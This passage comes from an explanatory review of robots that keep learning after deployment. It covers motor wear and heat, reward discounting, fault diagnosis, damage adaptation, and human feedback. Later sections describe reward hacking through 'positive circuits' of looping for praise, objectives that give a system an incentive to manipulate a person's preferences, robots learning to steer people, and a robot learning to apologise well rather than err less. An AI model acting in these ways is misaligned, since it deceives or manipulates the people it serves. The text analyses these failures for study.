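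The robot practised behaviours in pairs, such as opening and closing a drawer, so that each success set up the next attempt. This is the simplest form of learning without resets, because a person had already chosen tasks that the robot could undo. Each behaviour took 51 to 145 tries. In 110 test trials, the robot succeeded 100 times on the first try and 10 times on the second, after learning from the failure.

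Marking safe places worked partly because the designers had programmed the robot's movements and the robot learned only where to apply them. A user could therefore picture everything it might do to a drawer. A vision-language-action model can produce almost any movement the arm allows. A stretch of counter that is safe for a robot pressing a switch may be dangerous for one learning to lift a pan.

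## Wear and damage to the robot's own body

Learning wears down a robot's body because it takes many more movements than repeating a fixed routine, and trial movements are often rougher. Nguyen and Kemp's robot needed up to 145 tries to learn one way of handling a switch or drawer, and every try used its motors, joints and gripper. As the body wears, a policy that worked last month may fail.

Amodei and colleagues' test classifies these two effects differently. If the reward counts successful grasps but leaves out the cost of new fingers, a robot with perfect knowledge would still wear its fingers out whenever doing so earned more reward, so the objective is misspecified. But when a joint loosens and an old policy stops working, the objective may be exactly right, and it is the problem the policy has to solve that has changed.

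### What practice did to a small walking robot

*The Open Ant* (Lupu, Spieler and colleagues, 2026) describes a four-legged robot built to withstand learning. It weighs 1.2 kilograms, has a 3D-printed body and eight motors, and draws power through a cable so it never has to recharge. Its reward is the distance it moves in a required direction, and that direction reverses when the robot leaves a circle 60 centimetres across.

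The team tested SARSA(λ), a simple learning method, and soft actor-critic (SAC), which trains neural networks, in five 80-minute trials each. Five more trials used SAC on a cheaper version of the robot. With some help, the robots learned to walk in all 15 trials. One broke a leg, possibly because a missing screw had put too much load on the part, and carried on after a repair that took less than 10 minutes. Others got tangled in their cables, and someone had to pause the trial and free them. This happened more with SAC, which also made the robots move more.

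In earlier runs, walking had worn holes in the robot's feet and cracked its leg housings, a hip cover and the outer shell. The motors had also briefly lost contact with the computer. Using an oscilloscope, the team traced this to voltage drops, probably because vibration was shaking a power connector loose. The feet also ground fine dust from the wooden floor, which changed their grip. The team reinforced the printed parts, put rubbery socks on the feet and replaced the connector.

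Lupu and colleagues also shortened the roughest part of the learning, the random movement at the start. SAC normally begins with 5,000 random steps, which would take ten minutes on this robot. They cut this to 2,000 steps, or four minutes, and the robot learned about as well.

Heat was harder to deal with. The turning force, or torque, that each knee motor needs to hold the robot up is

torque = (m × g / n) × L × sin θ,

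where m is the robot's mass, g is gravity, n is the number of legs on the ground, L is the length of the lower leg and θ is its angle from the vertical. With two legs down, a lower leg of 16 centimetres and an angle of 45 degrees, each knee needs about 0.66 newton metres, and its motor has a nominal torque of 0.82. The cheaper version is lighter and needs 0.54, but its motors have a nominal torque of only 0.28.

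A stress test held the robot's joints still under a heavy load while the motors kept pushing. One of the cheap knee motors reached its limit of 72°C and shut down after about 30 minutes. The better motors, which have a limit of 80°C, ran for the full hour. Heat sinks lowered the better motors' peak temperatures but did little for the cheap ones, probably because their plastic housings trap the heat. The cheap motors' plastic gears also wear sooner. With the better motors, the parts cost about $2,200, compared with $500 for the cheaper version.

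How hot a motor gets depends partly on what the robot learns. By the same formula, a gait that keeps the lower legs at 60 degrees needs 0.82 newton metres, the full nominal torque of the better motor. The reward depends only on progress across the floor, and although the robot can report its motor temperatures, the learner's standard inputs don't include them. A learner with this reward and these inputs cannot detect that a gait is slowly overheating a knee.

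### When the same command has a different effect

In *How to Train Your Robot with Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Ibarz, Tan and colleagues (2020) review their own experiments with grasping arms and walking robots, mostly at Google. Their best policy from one grasping project was sensitive to wear on the gripper's fingers, and its performance fell by a consistent 5% after as few as 800 grasps on a single robot. In extreme cases, a walking policy stopped working within a few weeks because the robot's body had changed so much. They name battery level, wear and hardware failure as the main causes of such changes.

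Eight hundred grasps is very few for a robot that learns by trial and error. In another of the team's projects, a policy improved from 86% to 96% success by learning from 28,000 further grasps. If the project's seven arms shared these equally, each arm made 4,000 grasps, five times as many as it took to lower the earlier policy's success by 5%.

Ibarz and colleagues conclude that robots need to keep adapting during use, but explain that adapting by trial risks damaging them. Exploration makes a walking robot's motors jerk, which causes severe wear, and repeated falls quickly damage the rest of the robot. Continual learning can therefore both compensate for wear and cause more of it, and whether it helps overall depends on how rough the trials are.

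The seven grasping arms ran day and night, with one person looking after them. To make this possible, the team rejected any movement that would take an arm outside the space above its bin, limited the arm's speed, and used a force sensor at the wrist to stop it on impact. The learner could not distinguish a stopped movement from one that fell short. Stopping the arm limits the damage from each collision, but it does not train the learner to avoid collisions unless designers also add a penalty for them.

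### What a faster grasp costs later

A reward can favour a method that wears out the robot faster. Suppose a robot can grasp in two ways, both of which start with a 96% success rate. Method A snaps the fingers shut and makes 360 grasps an hour, but it wears the fingers enough that the success rate falls by 5 percentage points every 800 grasps. Method B closes the fingers gently and makes 300 grasps an hour, and its success rate falls by 1 point every 800 grasps.

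| | A (fast) | B (gentle) |
|---|---|---|
| Successes in the first hour | 342 | 287 |
| Success rate after 8 hours | 78% | 93% |
| Total successes after 8 hours | 2,506 | 2,268 |
| Success rate after 8,000 grasps | 46% | 86% |
| Average successes per hour over 8,000 grasps | 256 | 273 |

Over 8,000 grasps, A's success rate falls steadily from 96% to 46%. Its average is 71%, or about 256 successes an hour at 360 grasps an hour. B averages 91%, or 273 successes an hour at 300 grasps an hour. After a full eight-hour shift, A is still ahead by about 240 successes, so an engineer who compared them over that time would choose A. B's total overtakes A's only after about sixteen and a half hours.

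The fast method, A, can still be the better choice. If someone fits new fingers every 800 grasps, taking ten minutes each time, A averages about 313 successes an hour and easily beats B, but it uses up ten sets of fingers over 8,000 grasps. Which method is better depends on the price of fingers and whether someone is there to change them, and a reward for successful grasps doesn't account for these factors.

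Such a reward also leaves out most of the successes lost to wear. Many learners treat each grasp as a separate attempt and add up reward only until it ends. If the first grasp wears the fingers and the five-hundredth fails as a result, the failure lowers only the five-hundredth grasp's total. Giving later rewards more weight within an attempt doesn't change this.

A robot that works without breaks, such as the Open Ant, has no such boundary, but discounting has much the same effect. With SAC, Lupu and colleagues used a discount γ of 0.99 per step of 0.12 seconds, so reward a minute later counts for less than 1% of its value. The horizon, commonly defined as the length of a step divided by (1 − γ), is 12 seconds here. In the grasping example, a learner would prefer B only if its horizon were longer than about eight hours, which requires a discount of about 0.999996 with steps of 0.12 seconds.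 The learner would then have to detect a tiny effect of each grasp among everything else that happened over those hours, which would probably take far too much data.

Penalizing wear directly is more practical. Each fast grasp lowers the success rate of every later grasp by 0.00625 percentage points. In a run of 8,000 grasps, each grasp is followed by 4,000 others on average, so a fast grasp reduces the expected number of later successes by 0.25, and a gentle one by 0.05. If the designers subtract these amounts from the reward, A is worth 0.71 per grasp and B 0.91, and the learner can compare them without waiting for the fingers to wear out. To set the penalties, however, the designers must already know how fast each way of grasping wears the fingers. Han and colleagues recommend recording wear and repairs, along with robot time and human effort, as part of what it takes to improve a robot,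 and such records would be a good starting point for estimating these rates.

### Worn fingers, a worse policy or a darker room

A robot's success rate may slip from 96% to 91% because its fingers have worn smooth, because the latest update made the policy worse, or because the room has changed, and the rate alone doesn't show which. Ibarz and colleagues, for example, found that their laboratory's ceiling lights were switching off automatically at night, so the robots were collecting nearly black images.

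A learner can also fail for no visible reason. After about 40 hours of simulated practice, one of Lupu and colleagues' walking agents almost stopped making progress, then later recovered. The physical robot had a similar drop, and the team could not explain either. Nothing wears out in their simulator, so a sudden drop on a physical robot isn't, by itself, good evidence of wear.

Comparing last week's results with this week's cannot separate these causes. Ibarz and colleagues recommend A/B testing, in which the robot switches between two policies so that both work with the same fingers in the same light. To have an 80% chance of detecting a drop from 96% to 91%, an engineer needs about 380 grasps with each policy, or 760 in total. That is almost as many as it took to wear the fingers enough to cause that drop.

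An A/B test compares policies, but it doesn't show whether a robot's hand has worn or the room has changed. To find out, engineers could keep a frozen copy of an old policy and occasionally run it on both the learning robot and a lightly used robot in the same room. If the old policy performs worse than it used to only on the learning robot, the cause is probably that robot's body. If it performs worse on both, the room has probably changed. If it works as well as ever on both but the current policy doesn't, the learning itself has made the policy worse, for example through forgetting.

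In a fleet, part of this comparison takes almost no extra work. All the robots share a policy, so a robot that falls behind the others probably has a fault. But if most of the grippers are worn, a shared update that suits them may work less well on a robot with new ones.

The diagnosis matters because the causes have different remedies. Han and colleagues similarly distinguish between skills that a robot has forgotten, skills that it still has but no longer selects, and skills that no longer fit its changed body. Retraining helps with forgotten skills, but a robot with a shifted camera may only need recalibration. If it retrains instead, it puts more wear on its joints to compensate for a fault that a technician could have fixed in minutes.

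### Smoother trials

A learning robot usually explores by adding a new random number to every command, many times a second. Raffin, Kober and Stulp (2020), in *Smooth Exploration for Robotic Reinforcement Learning*, tried this on the neck of a humanoid robot at the German Aerospace Center. Four tendons move the neck, and the learner adjusted their tension 30 times a second. The researchers had to stop early because the rapid changes were rubbing the tendons against their bearings and would have broken them. They had kept every tension between 10 and 40 newtons for safety, but this did not limit how often the tension changed. A safety filter that checks each command separately would also allow these rapid changes.

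In their method, called gSDE, the random part of a command depends on the robot's situation:

command = policy's choice + Θ × features of the situation.

Θ is a set of random numbers that the learner redraws only every n steps. Until the next draw, the robot deviates in similar ways in similar situations, so it tries a consistently different movement instead of trembling around the old one. With n = 1, the method is ordinary noise. A very large n gives smooth movement, but the robot tries fewer alternatives.

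Raffin and colleagues measure jerkiness by taking the change between successive commands as a fraction of the largest possible change, squaring it, averaging the squares and multiplying by 100. A command that jumps by a fifth of its range at every step scores 4. On four simulated walking robots, ordinary noise scored between 3.6 and 5.1. Using gSDE with n = 8 lowered the scores by 15% to 33%. The total reward was slightly higher on three of the robots and slightly lower on the fourth.

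After two hours of training with gSDE on the physical neck, the policy had average errors below 3 millimetres and 3 degrees, as did a controller that engineers built from a detailed model of the neck. A policy trained for the same time with ordinary noise and a filter that smoothed its commands was just as accurate but much more jittery.

These results strongly support smoother exploration, since it reduces performance little or not at all. But the jerkiness score is only a proxy for wear. For example, a motor that pushes steadily against a stuck drawer scores zero even as it overheats.

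### Estimating which joint is weak

A robot may be able to work around a weak joint if it knows which joint is weak. Zhang, Wang and Zuo (2026), in *Joint-Health-Aware Reinforcement Learning for Robust Robot Control Under Actuator Degradation*, give each joint a health value h between 0 and 1, and model damage as

executed command = h × intended command.

Each joint has a value h, the fraction of the policy's command that it carries out (60% at h = 0.6). A network called HealthNet estimates each h by comparing the robot's last ten commands with what happened after them, and the policy receives these estimates along with its usual inputs. During training, the simulator sets the true values of h, which are used to correct HealthNet's estimates.

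Zhang and colleagues compared this with a policy trained only on healthy joints and with one trained on the same weakened joints but without the estimates. They ran all the tests in simulation. The walking figures are total rewards, and the arm figures are success rates.

| Test with weakened joints | Trained on healthy joints | Trained on weak joints, no estimates | With health estimates |
|---|---|---|---|
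| Two-legged Walker, walking | 633 | 642 | 776 |
| Four-legged Go2, flat ground | 12.4 | 18.2 | 36.1 |
| Two-legged Cassie, flat ground | 14.9 | 16.9 | 52.1 |
| Panda arm, stacking cubes | 12.2% | 11.1% | 27.4% |
| Panda arm, picking up objects | 40.6% | 42.0% | 46.5% |

Practice with weak joints helped little unless the policy also had estimates of which joints were weak. Replacing the separate estimates with a single number for the whole body cut performance to 82% of the full method's. The full method did no better than the policy trained on healthy joints in about 16% of the damage conditions for Cassie and 18% of those for the arm.

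The tests used the same kind of damage as the training, and each joint's health usually stayed fixed throughout an attempt. Real joints also stick, respond late or weaken with use, and Zhang and colleagues leave such faults, and tests on physical robots, to future work. HealthNet would probably not detect a smooth fingertip, because the finger joint still moves exactly as commanded.

Fixed health values also bring back the problem of delayed damage. In this simulator, a policy can make up for a joint at 60% by sending it a command two-thirds larger, and the joint never gets worse. On a physical robot, the extra effort could wear the joint out sooner, but nothing in the simulator trains the policy to avoid that wear.

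### Walking with a missing leg

Some damage is sudden. Cully, Clune and colleagues (2014) showed in *Robots that can adapt like animals* that a six-legged robot could recover from a broken leg in about a minute. Before the damage, a simulation of the robot had produced a map of about 13,000 gaits that used the legs in different proportions, and their predicted speeds.

When its speed drops, the robot tries the most promising gait on the map and measures the result. It corrects the predictions for that gait and for similar ones. For example, if a gait that relies on the middle left leg fails, the robot also lowers the predicted speeds of other gaits that rely on that leg. It stops searching when a gait reaches 90% of the best speed it still predicts for any gait. The search typically took eight trials and 66 seconds when the robot's legs were damaged.

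| Condition | Standard gait (m/s) | After adaptation (m/s) | Share of undamaged speed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Undamaged | 0.24 | 0.32 | 100% |
| One leg half as long | 0.04 | 0.24 | 75% |
| One leg without power | 0.03 | 0.22 | 69% |
| One leg missing | 0.04 | 0.21 | 66% |
| Two legs missing | 0.05 | 0.17 | 53% |
| Makeshift repair to one leg | 0.12 | 0.30 | 94% |

The robot never works out what is broken, which is the method's main advantage because engineers can't foresee every kind of damage or fit a sensor for each. Most of the searching is also done in advance in simulation, which puts less strain on the damaged body. The same approach worked for 14 kinds of joint damage in a robot arm, usually in less than 30 seconds.

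The six-legged robot only had to walk fast and could ignore its surroundings. *Reset-free Trial-and-Error Learning for Robot Damage Recovery* (Chatzilygeroudis, Vassiliades and Mouret, 2016) tested a similar robot that adapted while walking to a series of targets, in some tests around an obstacle. It planned one three-second movement at a time, compared each result with its prediction and corrected its map. With a middle leg missing, the physical robot needed 13 movements per target in one arena and 18 in another, compared with 28 and 25 for a robot that planned in the same way but never corrected its map. Each comparison rests on only five runs, but the simulation results were consistent with them. In the simulations, damaged robots recovered between 52% and 80% of their original ability.

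Chatzilygeroudis and colleagues warn that too many trials could damage a robot further. They also think the method should eventually run all the time to compensate for gradual wear. Their version could not do this because its calculations slow down as data accumulate, which limits it to learning from a few hundred movements.

### When adapting hides the need for repair

A robot can sometimes adapt to damage so well that its results no longer show it. In *Real-Time Reinforcement Learning for Dynamic Tasks with a Parallel Soft Robot*, Avtges, Ketchum and colleagues (2025) trained a platform to balance a sliding puck by tilting. Six soft, 3D-printed struts hold the platform up, and each lengthens or shortens when a motor twists it. Halfway through a session of about 16 minutes, the researchers damaged three of the struts, either by overextending them until they buckled or by cutting through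 their main supports with bolt cutters. They then resumed training without a reset. Over five runs with each kind of damage, the platform was balancing the puck almost exactly as well by the end as an undamaged one.

People who steered the platform by hand found it harder to control after the damage. This didn't show in the puck's position because the learner only had to control the tilt in two directions and had six struts to do it with. The spare struts made up for the broken ones, which left the platform with fewer spares. Avtges and colleagues leave methods for sensing such damage to future work.

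The same learner also copes with ordinary wear. After about 80 hours of use, a strut was 12 millimetres shorter than a new one and lengthened by 13.8 millimetres per radian of twist instead of 12.3. A twist meant to add 20 millimetres would therefore add about 22.4. It makes sense for a robot to adjust to changes of this size, because replacing struts after every few hours of wear would take up nearly all of a technician's time.

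Whether a robot should adapt to serious damage depends on whether anyone can repair it. Chatzilygeroudis and colleagues imagine a damaged robot that has to find its way out of a building. If it has lost one of its six legs, it should keep walking on the other five. A kitchen robot with a failing elbow could wait a day for a technician, and until then it probably shouldn't lift pans of hot water. Adapting may also speed up the next failure, because when a six-legged robot walks on five legs, each leg carries 20% more weight on average.

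Cully and colleagues' stopping rule makes it easy to overlook lasting damage. The robot compares each gait with the best it still expects to find, and this expectation falls as gaits fail. It can therefore satisfy the rule and stop at 0.21 metres per second, although it walked at 0.32 before it lost the leg. Han and colleagues point out that a backup controller that often steps in can also hide that the learned policy is getting worse.

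A robot often already has the information it needs to raise an alarm. Cully and colleagues' robot could keep its original speed as a fixed baseline and request a repair whenever its recovered speed is more than 10% lower. This rule would have caught all four kinds of leg damage in their tests without raising an alarm for the makeshift repair. HealthNet's estimates could serve the same purpose for single joints, if they prove accurate on physical robots.

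No rule based on task results would have caught the cut struts, because the results barely changed. An engineer would have to measure the body directly, for example by having the robot repeat a fixed set of movements every morning and comparing its motor currents, temperatures and joint positions with readings taken when it was new. The policy controlling these movements has to stay frozen, or the robot may learn to compensate for the fault during the test as well.

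## People who teach the robot and adapt to it

People watch a robot and adjust to it, whereas a loose joint only changes what a command does. While a household robot learns from the people in a home, they learn what they can trust it with, get tired of praising it, and start moving their chairs out of its way. All of this changes the data the robot learns from next.

### Praise for improvement

In *Interactive Learning from Policy-Dependent Human Feedback* (2017), MacGlashan, Ho and colleagues asked people online to train a virtual dog to reach a goal quickly without crossing a patch of green tiles. Each person first watched two runs, in which "bad" dogs walked straight across the green, "good" dogs took the shortest route around it, and "alright" dogs took a longer one. On the third run, every dog took the longer route. People rated each step from −50 (a mild electric shock) to +50 (praise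 and treats).

The first step of the third run was identical for all the dogs, but people rated it +9.8 on average for dogs that had been bad, −18.3 for those that had been alright and −10.8 for those that had been good. Individual ratings varied widely, but people clearly tended to judge the step against the dog's usual behavior.

Ordinary reinforcement learning assumes that reward depends on the situation and the action. Feedback from people also depends on the learner's policy at the time, so no fixed reward function can reproduce it. For example, people may praise a robot for a good grip in its first week, when it is still clumsy, and later stop. A robot that learns from this praise may then treat the same grip as a bad one.

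MacGlashan and colleagues suggest that people's feedback resembles a quantity called the *advantage*:

A(s, a) = Q(s, a) − V(s),

where Q(s, a) is the total reward to expect after taking action a in situation s, and V(s) is the total to expect if the robot does what it usually does. Suppose dragging a cup is worth 2, holding it by the rim 6, and holding it by the handle 10. For a robot that usually drags cups, holding one by the rim has an advantage of 6 − 2 = 4. Once the robot nearly always uses the handle, holding a cup by the rim has an advantage of −4. Using the handle now has an advantage of about 0, which fits people's habit of praising a skill less once the learner has mastered it.

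The COACH learning method treats each piece of a trainer's feedback as an estimate of the advantage, which is how much better or worse an action is than the robot's current average behaviour. In a test on a physical robot, a small wheeled TurtleBot learned five behaviours, such as following a ball, in less than two minutes each. The trainer was a co-author of the COACH paper, so the test doesn't show how well the method would work with an ordinary resident.

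An older method, TAMER, treats feedback as a sample of a fixed score for each action. Researchers used a burst of rewards to train a TAMER robot to stay still when it saw a ball, then trained it to drive forward when it saw only a cylinder. When both were in view, the robot correctly stayed still, and the trainer rewarded it once. Because this single reward was weaker than the earlier burst, it lowered the score for staying still, and the robot drove forward. A resident could damage such a robot's skills by praising them less enthusiastically than before.

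### A loop that earns praise

A different problem appears when a robot adds up praise over time, as it would any other reward. People give more praise than punishment. In *Reinforcement Learning from Human Reward*, Knox and Stone examined data from two earlier experiments and found that 45 of 46 trainers had done so, including several whose learners could hardly clear a line in Tetris. If a series of actions brings the robot back to where it started and earns more praise than scolding, the robot can repeat it forever. Knox and Stone call such a series a *positive circuit*.

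Suppose a resident gives the cup-carrying robot +1 for picking up a cup, +1 for carrying it towards the sink, and +3 for putting it in, which ends the task. If the robot takes the cup back to the table instead, the resident gives it −1. Picking up the cup, carrying it and taking it back therefore earns +1 in three steps, and the robot can start again. The discounted totals are

finishing: 1 + γ + 3γ²

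looping forever: (1 + γ − γ²) / (1 − γ³).

| Discount γ | Finishing | Looping forever |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 2.25 | 1.43 |
| 0.9 | 4.33 | 4.02 |
| 0.95 | 4.66 | 7.34 |
| 0.99 | 4.93 | 34.00 |

When γ is above about 0.91, the robot gets more reward by never finishing. With a γ of 0.99, the resident would have to give a reward of about 33 for putting the cup in the sink to make finishing worthwhile. The resident could also eliminate the loop by giving −2 or less for taking the cup back, which would cancel the praise for the first two steps.

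People don't seem to do this naturally. In *Teaching with Rewards and Punishments* (Ho, Littman and colleagues, 2015), 39 people rated single moves by virtual dogs on a scale from −1 to +1. The dogs were supposed to follow a path to a house and keep out of the garden. A six-step circuit along the path and back through the garden earned +1.20 on average, and the total was positive for 36 of the 39 people. Yet 92% of them said that a dog would rather get two scoldings and four praises than nothing. Many people also praised a dog for being on the path even when it was walking away from the house, so a dog could have earned praise by pacing back and forth.

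Another 37 people taught a single dog over eight simulated days. They praised correct moves less as the dog improved, but it still earned an average of +0.67 for walking the circuit, and 24 of them gave it a positive total. But the dog walked the circuit only once, and a resident would probably stop praising a robot by the tenth time it carried the same cup back.

Knox and Stone tested this with learners that responded to their trainers. They had 42 people train a simulated robot to reach a goal in a grid world, with γ set between 0 and 1. Fewer robots reached the goal as γ increased. Of the 42 reward models learned from the trainers' feedback, 35 contained at least one positive circuit. The trainers had therefore not adapted enough to remove these circuits, although one noticed that the robot responded only to punishment.

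A separate test used 19 reward models from people who had trained a simulated car to climb a hill. With γ at 1, all 19 produced the worst possible performance, yet the car collected more predicted praise than with γ at 0. This is *reward hacking* by Skalse and colleagues' definition. A better learner would only find the loop sooner, because the designers misspecified the objective by treating feedback on an action as a reward to accumulate.

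Setting γ to 0 removes the loop, because the robot then considers only the praise for its next action. But it can no longer work out that an unpraised detour leads to the goal. Knox and Stone (2014) instead made the task continuous, so the robot could still receive praise after reaching the goal. This reduced the problem and in some cases solved it.

It might not always work, as the cup example shows. If a new cup is waiting after each delivery, the robot earns 5 every three steps by finishing and only 1 in the same time by looping. But if it has to wait more than 12 steps for the next cup, a far-sighted robot still earns more by looping. The same paper, *Framing reinforcement learning from human reward*, also found that loops can return when the learner updates its estimates mostly for situations near its current one.

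The robots in Wang and colleagues' fleet get a single reward at the end of each attempt. That reward can't create such a loop, but it also leaves out the guidance a person nearby could give during the attempt.

### When several people teach the same robot

When people give feedback based on the robot's current behaviour, their feedback also depends on what others have already taught it. Suppose a robot carries cups 20 centimetres above the table. Anna prefers 10, so she nudges its arm down by 10. Ben prefers 15, so he later nudges it up by 5. If Anna moves out and the owner deletes her corrections at her request, Ben's correction now raises the arm from the original 20 centimetres to 25. Without Anna, Ben would have nudged the arm down from 20 to 15.

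If Ben had taken over the arm and shown the robot the height he wanted, his correction would have been 15 centimetres whatever Anna had done before. *Who Taught the Robot That?* (Pathak and Krishna, 2026) reports the same difference in two simulated tasks with scripted users. When users took over control, removing one person's sessions and retraining on the rest in their original order produced almost the same robot as if that person had never been there. When users only nudged the robot, none of the tested methods achieved this.

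A log of who taught what was enough to identify one clearly harmful user, but using it to rank users by influence worked no better than counting their corrections. Engineers will therefore often struggle to trace a bad habit to a particular person, even when no one is sabotaging the robot.

### Rewards for changing people

A robot can also increase its reward by changing what people do or want. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024) presents a theoretical model in which a system's actions can alter a person's preferences, beliefs or emotions, which determine how the person rates the results. An objective creates an *incentive to influence* if every policy that is best for it makes the person's way of rating develop differently from how it would have if the system had done nothing.

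In one example, a system can show conspiracy theories to a man called Bob. Bob rates the first one at −100, but it turns him into a believer, and he rates each later one at +100. Doing nothing scores 0. If the system adds up Bob's ratings as he gives them, its total is −100 after one step, 0 after two, +100 after three and +800 after ten. A system that maximizes this total and plans at least three steps ahead can therefore be expected to convert him.

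A shorter planning horizon removes this incentive, but not all similar ones. Clickbait gets clicks immediately, and a system with a short horizon ignores the trust it loses later. Carroll and colleagues compare eight objectives and find problems with all of them. Scoring everything by Bob's original preferences protects him if he starts out as a sceptic, but if he starts out as a believer, the system will work to keep him one. If the system is forbidden to influence Bob at all, often its only option is to do nothing. The same is often true if it may act only when every set of preferences Bob could come to have rates the outcome at least as highly as doing nothing.

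This is why the usual explanation of misbehaviour, a misspecified objective, doesn't fit influence well. Bob's system has a bad objective, but calling it misspecified assumes there is a right one to compare it with. When the robot can change what a person wants, designers first have to decide whether the person's earlier or later preferences count, and they can't settle that by building a better reward model.

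### Steering an opponent in air hockey

Xie, Losey and colleagues (2020) showed on physical robots, in *Learning Latent Representations to Influence Multi-Agent Interaction*, that a robot can learn to steer another agent's behavior without being directly rewarded for it. Two robot arms played air hockey, one as the striker and the other as the blocker. After each shot, the striker changed its aim to avoid the place where the blocker had last blocked. The blocker earned a reward for every block and a bonus for blocking on the left.

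The blocker learned to use each round to predict where the striker would aim next. It was trained to maximise reward over many rounds, so it could choose a move for its effect on the striker's next shot. The blocker stopped 91% of the last 100 shots, while an ordinary learner that didn't model the striker stopped 44%. It also got the striker to aim left 41% of the time. The maximum was 50%, because the striker never aimed at the same place twice in a row. Against a version trained to maximise reward in each round separately, the striker spread its shots evenly over left, middle and right.

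Steering people proved harder. Xie and colleagues planned to test the steering version against people, but it had learned to block with the edge of its paddle, which failed when human shots were less precise. The version without steering blocked 29 of 40 shots from one human expert.

People also stop responding once they have learned what a robot does. Sagheb, Parekh and colleagues (2025), in *A Unified Framework for Robots that Influence Humans over Long-Term Interaction*, had 45 people online and 10 in a driving simulator share a simulated road with a robot car for 36 trials. The car's objective was to slow them down without a collision, and it acted as if they would always respond the same way. At first people often gave way, but by the end the online participants passed the car more often and the simulator drivers got further along the road. The simulator drivers had practised beforehand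 until they reached expert scores, so better driving skills are unlikely to explain the change.

A robot can keep its influence for longer if it predicts how people will adapt. Sagheb and colleagues tested this approach in one study with 11 people and a drone and another with 20 people in simulated cars. Over more than 25 interactions, it influenced people more consistently than earlier methods did. An earlier paper, *Towards Robots that Influence Humans over Long-Term Interaction* (Sagheb, Mun and colleagues, 2022), found that robots also keep their influence for longer if they deliberately make their actions harder to anticipate. The designers chose that unpredictability, but a robot that keeps learning, and is rewarded for influencing people over many weeks, might learn it on its own, which would be bad in a machine that works within arm's reach of people.

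### The chairs in the hallway

Sagheb and colleagues count a robot as influential if its new behaviour earns it more reward and makes the person behave differently. Useful coordination and manipulation both fit this definition.

Suppose chairs often stand in a hallway that a robot uses. Driving around them takes 20 seconds per job. If the robot stops in front of them instead, it blocks the hallway until the resident moves them. The first three times, this takes a minute each. After that, she pushes the chairs in before the robot arrives. The robot has waited 180 seconds in total, so from the tenth job onwards, stopping has saved it time overall.

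The resident may be happy with this. She may like a clear hallway and understand that the robot works faster when she helps. Or she may have a bad back and move the chairs because she thinks the robot can't get past them. The robot's behaviour, her behaviour and the reward are the same in both cases, so the reward can't be used to tell them apart.

A reasonable test is to tell her what the robot has learned and that it can drive around the chairs. If she then stops moving them, the robot had been benefiting from her misunderstanding. The test works best early, because after six months she may have got used to the arrangement, an example of the problem Carroll and colleagues describe. She should also be able to leave the chairs out without getting worse service.

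A robot whose reward total ends with each attempt has no reason to spend three minutes training her, although the same short horizon leads it to overlook wear. But if an impatient resident already comes within 10 seconds, waiting is faster than the 20-second detour even within a single attempt, so the robot's own training will reinforce waiting. The robot can therefore learn to wait without planning to change anyone's behavior.

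### Trust in a robot that forgets

A robot that keeps learning is worth living with only if people know what they can rely on it to do. In *Continual Learning through Human-Robot Interaction*, Ayub, De Francesco and colleagues (2023) studied this with a physical Fetch robot, which has a wheeled base and one arm. Sixty students each taught it 25 household objects over five sessions spanning about 25 days, and asked it to point to objects on a table.

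The robot used one of three learning methods. The first trained only on the latest session's objects, so it tended to forget earlier ones. The second stored a compact description of each object and left the old descriptions unchanged. The third retrained on the images from every session.

| Learning method | Objects found, first session | Objects found, last session | Trust, all sessions (1–5) | Competence, last session (1–7) | Usability, all sessions (0–100) |
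|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Latest objects only | about 50% | about 25% | 1.88 | 3.27 | 63.7 |
| Stored descriptions | about 50% | about 50% | 2.86 | 4.49 | 74.3 |
| Retraining on everything | about 60% | about 45% | 2.67 | 4.63 | 72.7 |

Trust in the forgetful robot fell from 2.52 in the first session to 1.51 in the last, which is appropriate because the robot had become less reliable. But people didn't find the forgetful robot more work to teach or more uncomfortable to be around. A company that asked its customers only about effort and comfort would not learn that its robots were forgetting.

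Ayub and colleagues also found that the two better methods were right only about half the time with these students, although both methods exceed 90% accuracy on standard datasets or with researchers as teachers. The students showed each object about five times on average, from whatever angles they chose, and some used the name "cup" for several different cups.

The students also changed how they tested the robot. In later sessions, many of those with the forgetful robot asked mostly for new objects, and in their tests its accuracy looked similar to that of the robot with stored descriptions. Suppose a robot finds 50% of new objects and 10% of old ones. If a user tests all 25 objects after the last session, 5 of them new, it finds 18%. If four out of five requests are for new objects, it finds 42%. A fleet operator who judges a robot by its success on everyday requests would also miss this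 forgetting, because people stop asking for things that the robot gets wrong.

The participants were young and had nothing at stake, and the robot was unreliable from the start. It would be more dangerous if a robot worked well for months and then lost a single skill in an update, after its users had stopped checking. Five short sessions can't show how people would respond to such a robot.

Trust can also recover while a robot keeps making mistakes. *Do Mistakes Matter?* (2024) tested robots that helped with bathing and feeding. In the bathing task, younger adults' trust dropped when the errors began, then returned to its original level even though the errors continued. They may have correctly decided that the errors were harmless, or become used to them. Older participants, none of whom had experience with robots, were more likely to judge the feeding robot on things other than its performance,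 such as cost or ethics, so their ratings would be a poor guide to whether it was working properly.

*Human-Robot Interaction and Perceived Irrationality* (2024) found that trust tended to fall after five or more errors, but 84% of participants said they trusted the robot more when it admitted its mistakes. An honest admission helps people decide when to check the robot's work. But if the robot's reward includes users' ratings, it could learn to apologise well instead of making fewer mistakes, and people would then rely on it too much.

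### Distances and forces learned with other people

Misplaced trust matters most when the robot can hit someone. A robot that works for months without touching anyone may have learned a distance that is safe only for the people who were there, moving as carefully as they did. Robots in laboratories meet a narrow sample of people. Ayub and colleagues' participants were 18 to 37 years old, and the drivers in Sagheb and colleagues' simulator were about 25 on average.

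The distance a robot needs in order to stop before it meets an approaching person is roughly

d = u × (r + v/b) + v × r + v²/(2b),

where v is the robot's speed and b its braking, as in the earlier example of a robot heading for a wall, u is the person's speed and r is the robot's reaction time. The first term is how far the person moves before the robot has stopped. The table uses a reaction time of 0.1 seconds, braking of 2 metres per second squared and assumed speeds for the people.

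| Person | Speed (m/s) | Distance needed, robot at 1 m/s | Distance needed, robot at 0.3 m/s |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adult who slows down near the robot | 0.5 | 0.65 m | 0.18 m |
| The same adult, no longer slowing down | 1.4 | 1.19 m | 0.40 m |
| Running child | 2.5 | 1.85 m | 0.68 m |

If the robot loses reward for unnecessary stops, it might settle on keeping a distance of 0.8 metres from people at full speed. That is enough for careful adults, so the robot will not hit anyone until a grandchild visits or the adults stop being careful. As with the first wine glass, even a perfect penalty would come too late to prevent the first collision.

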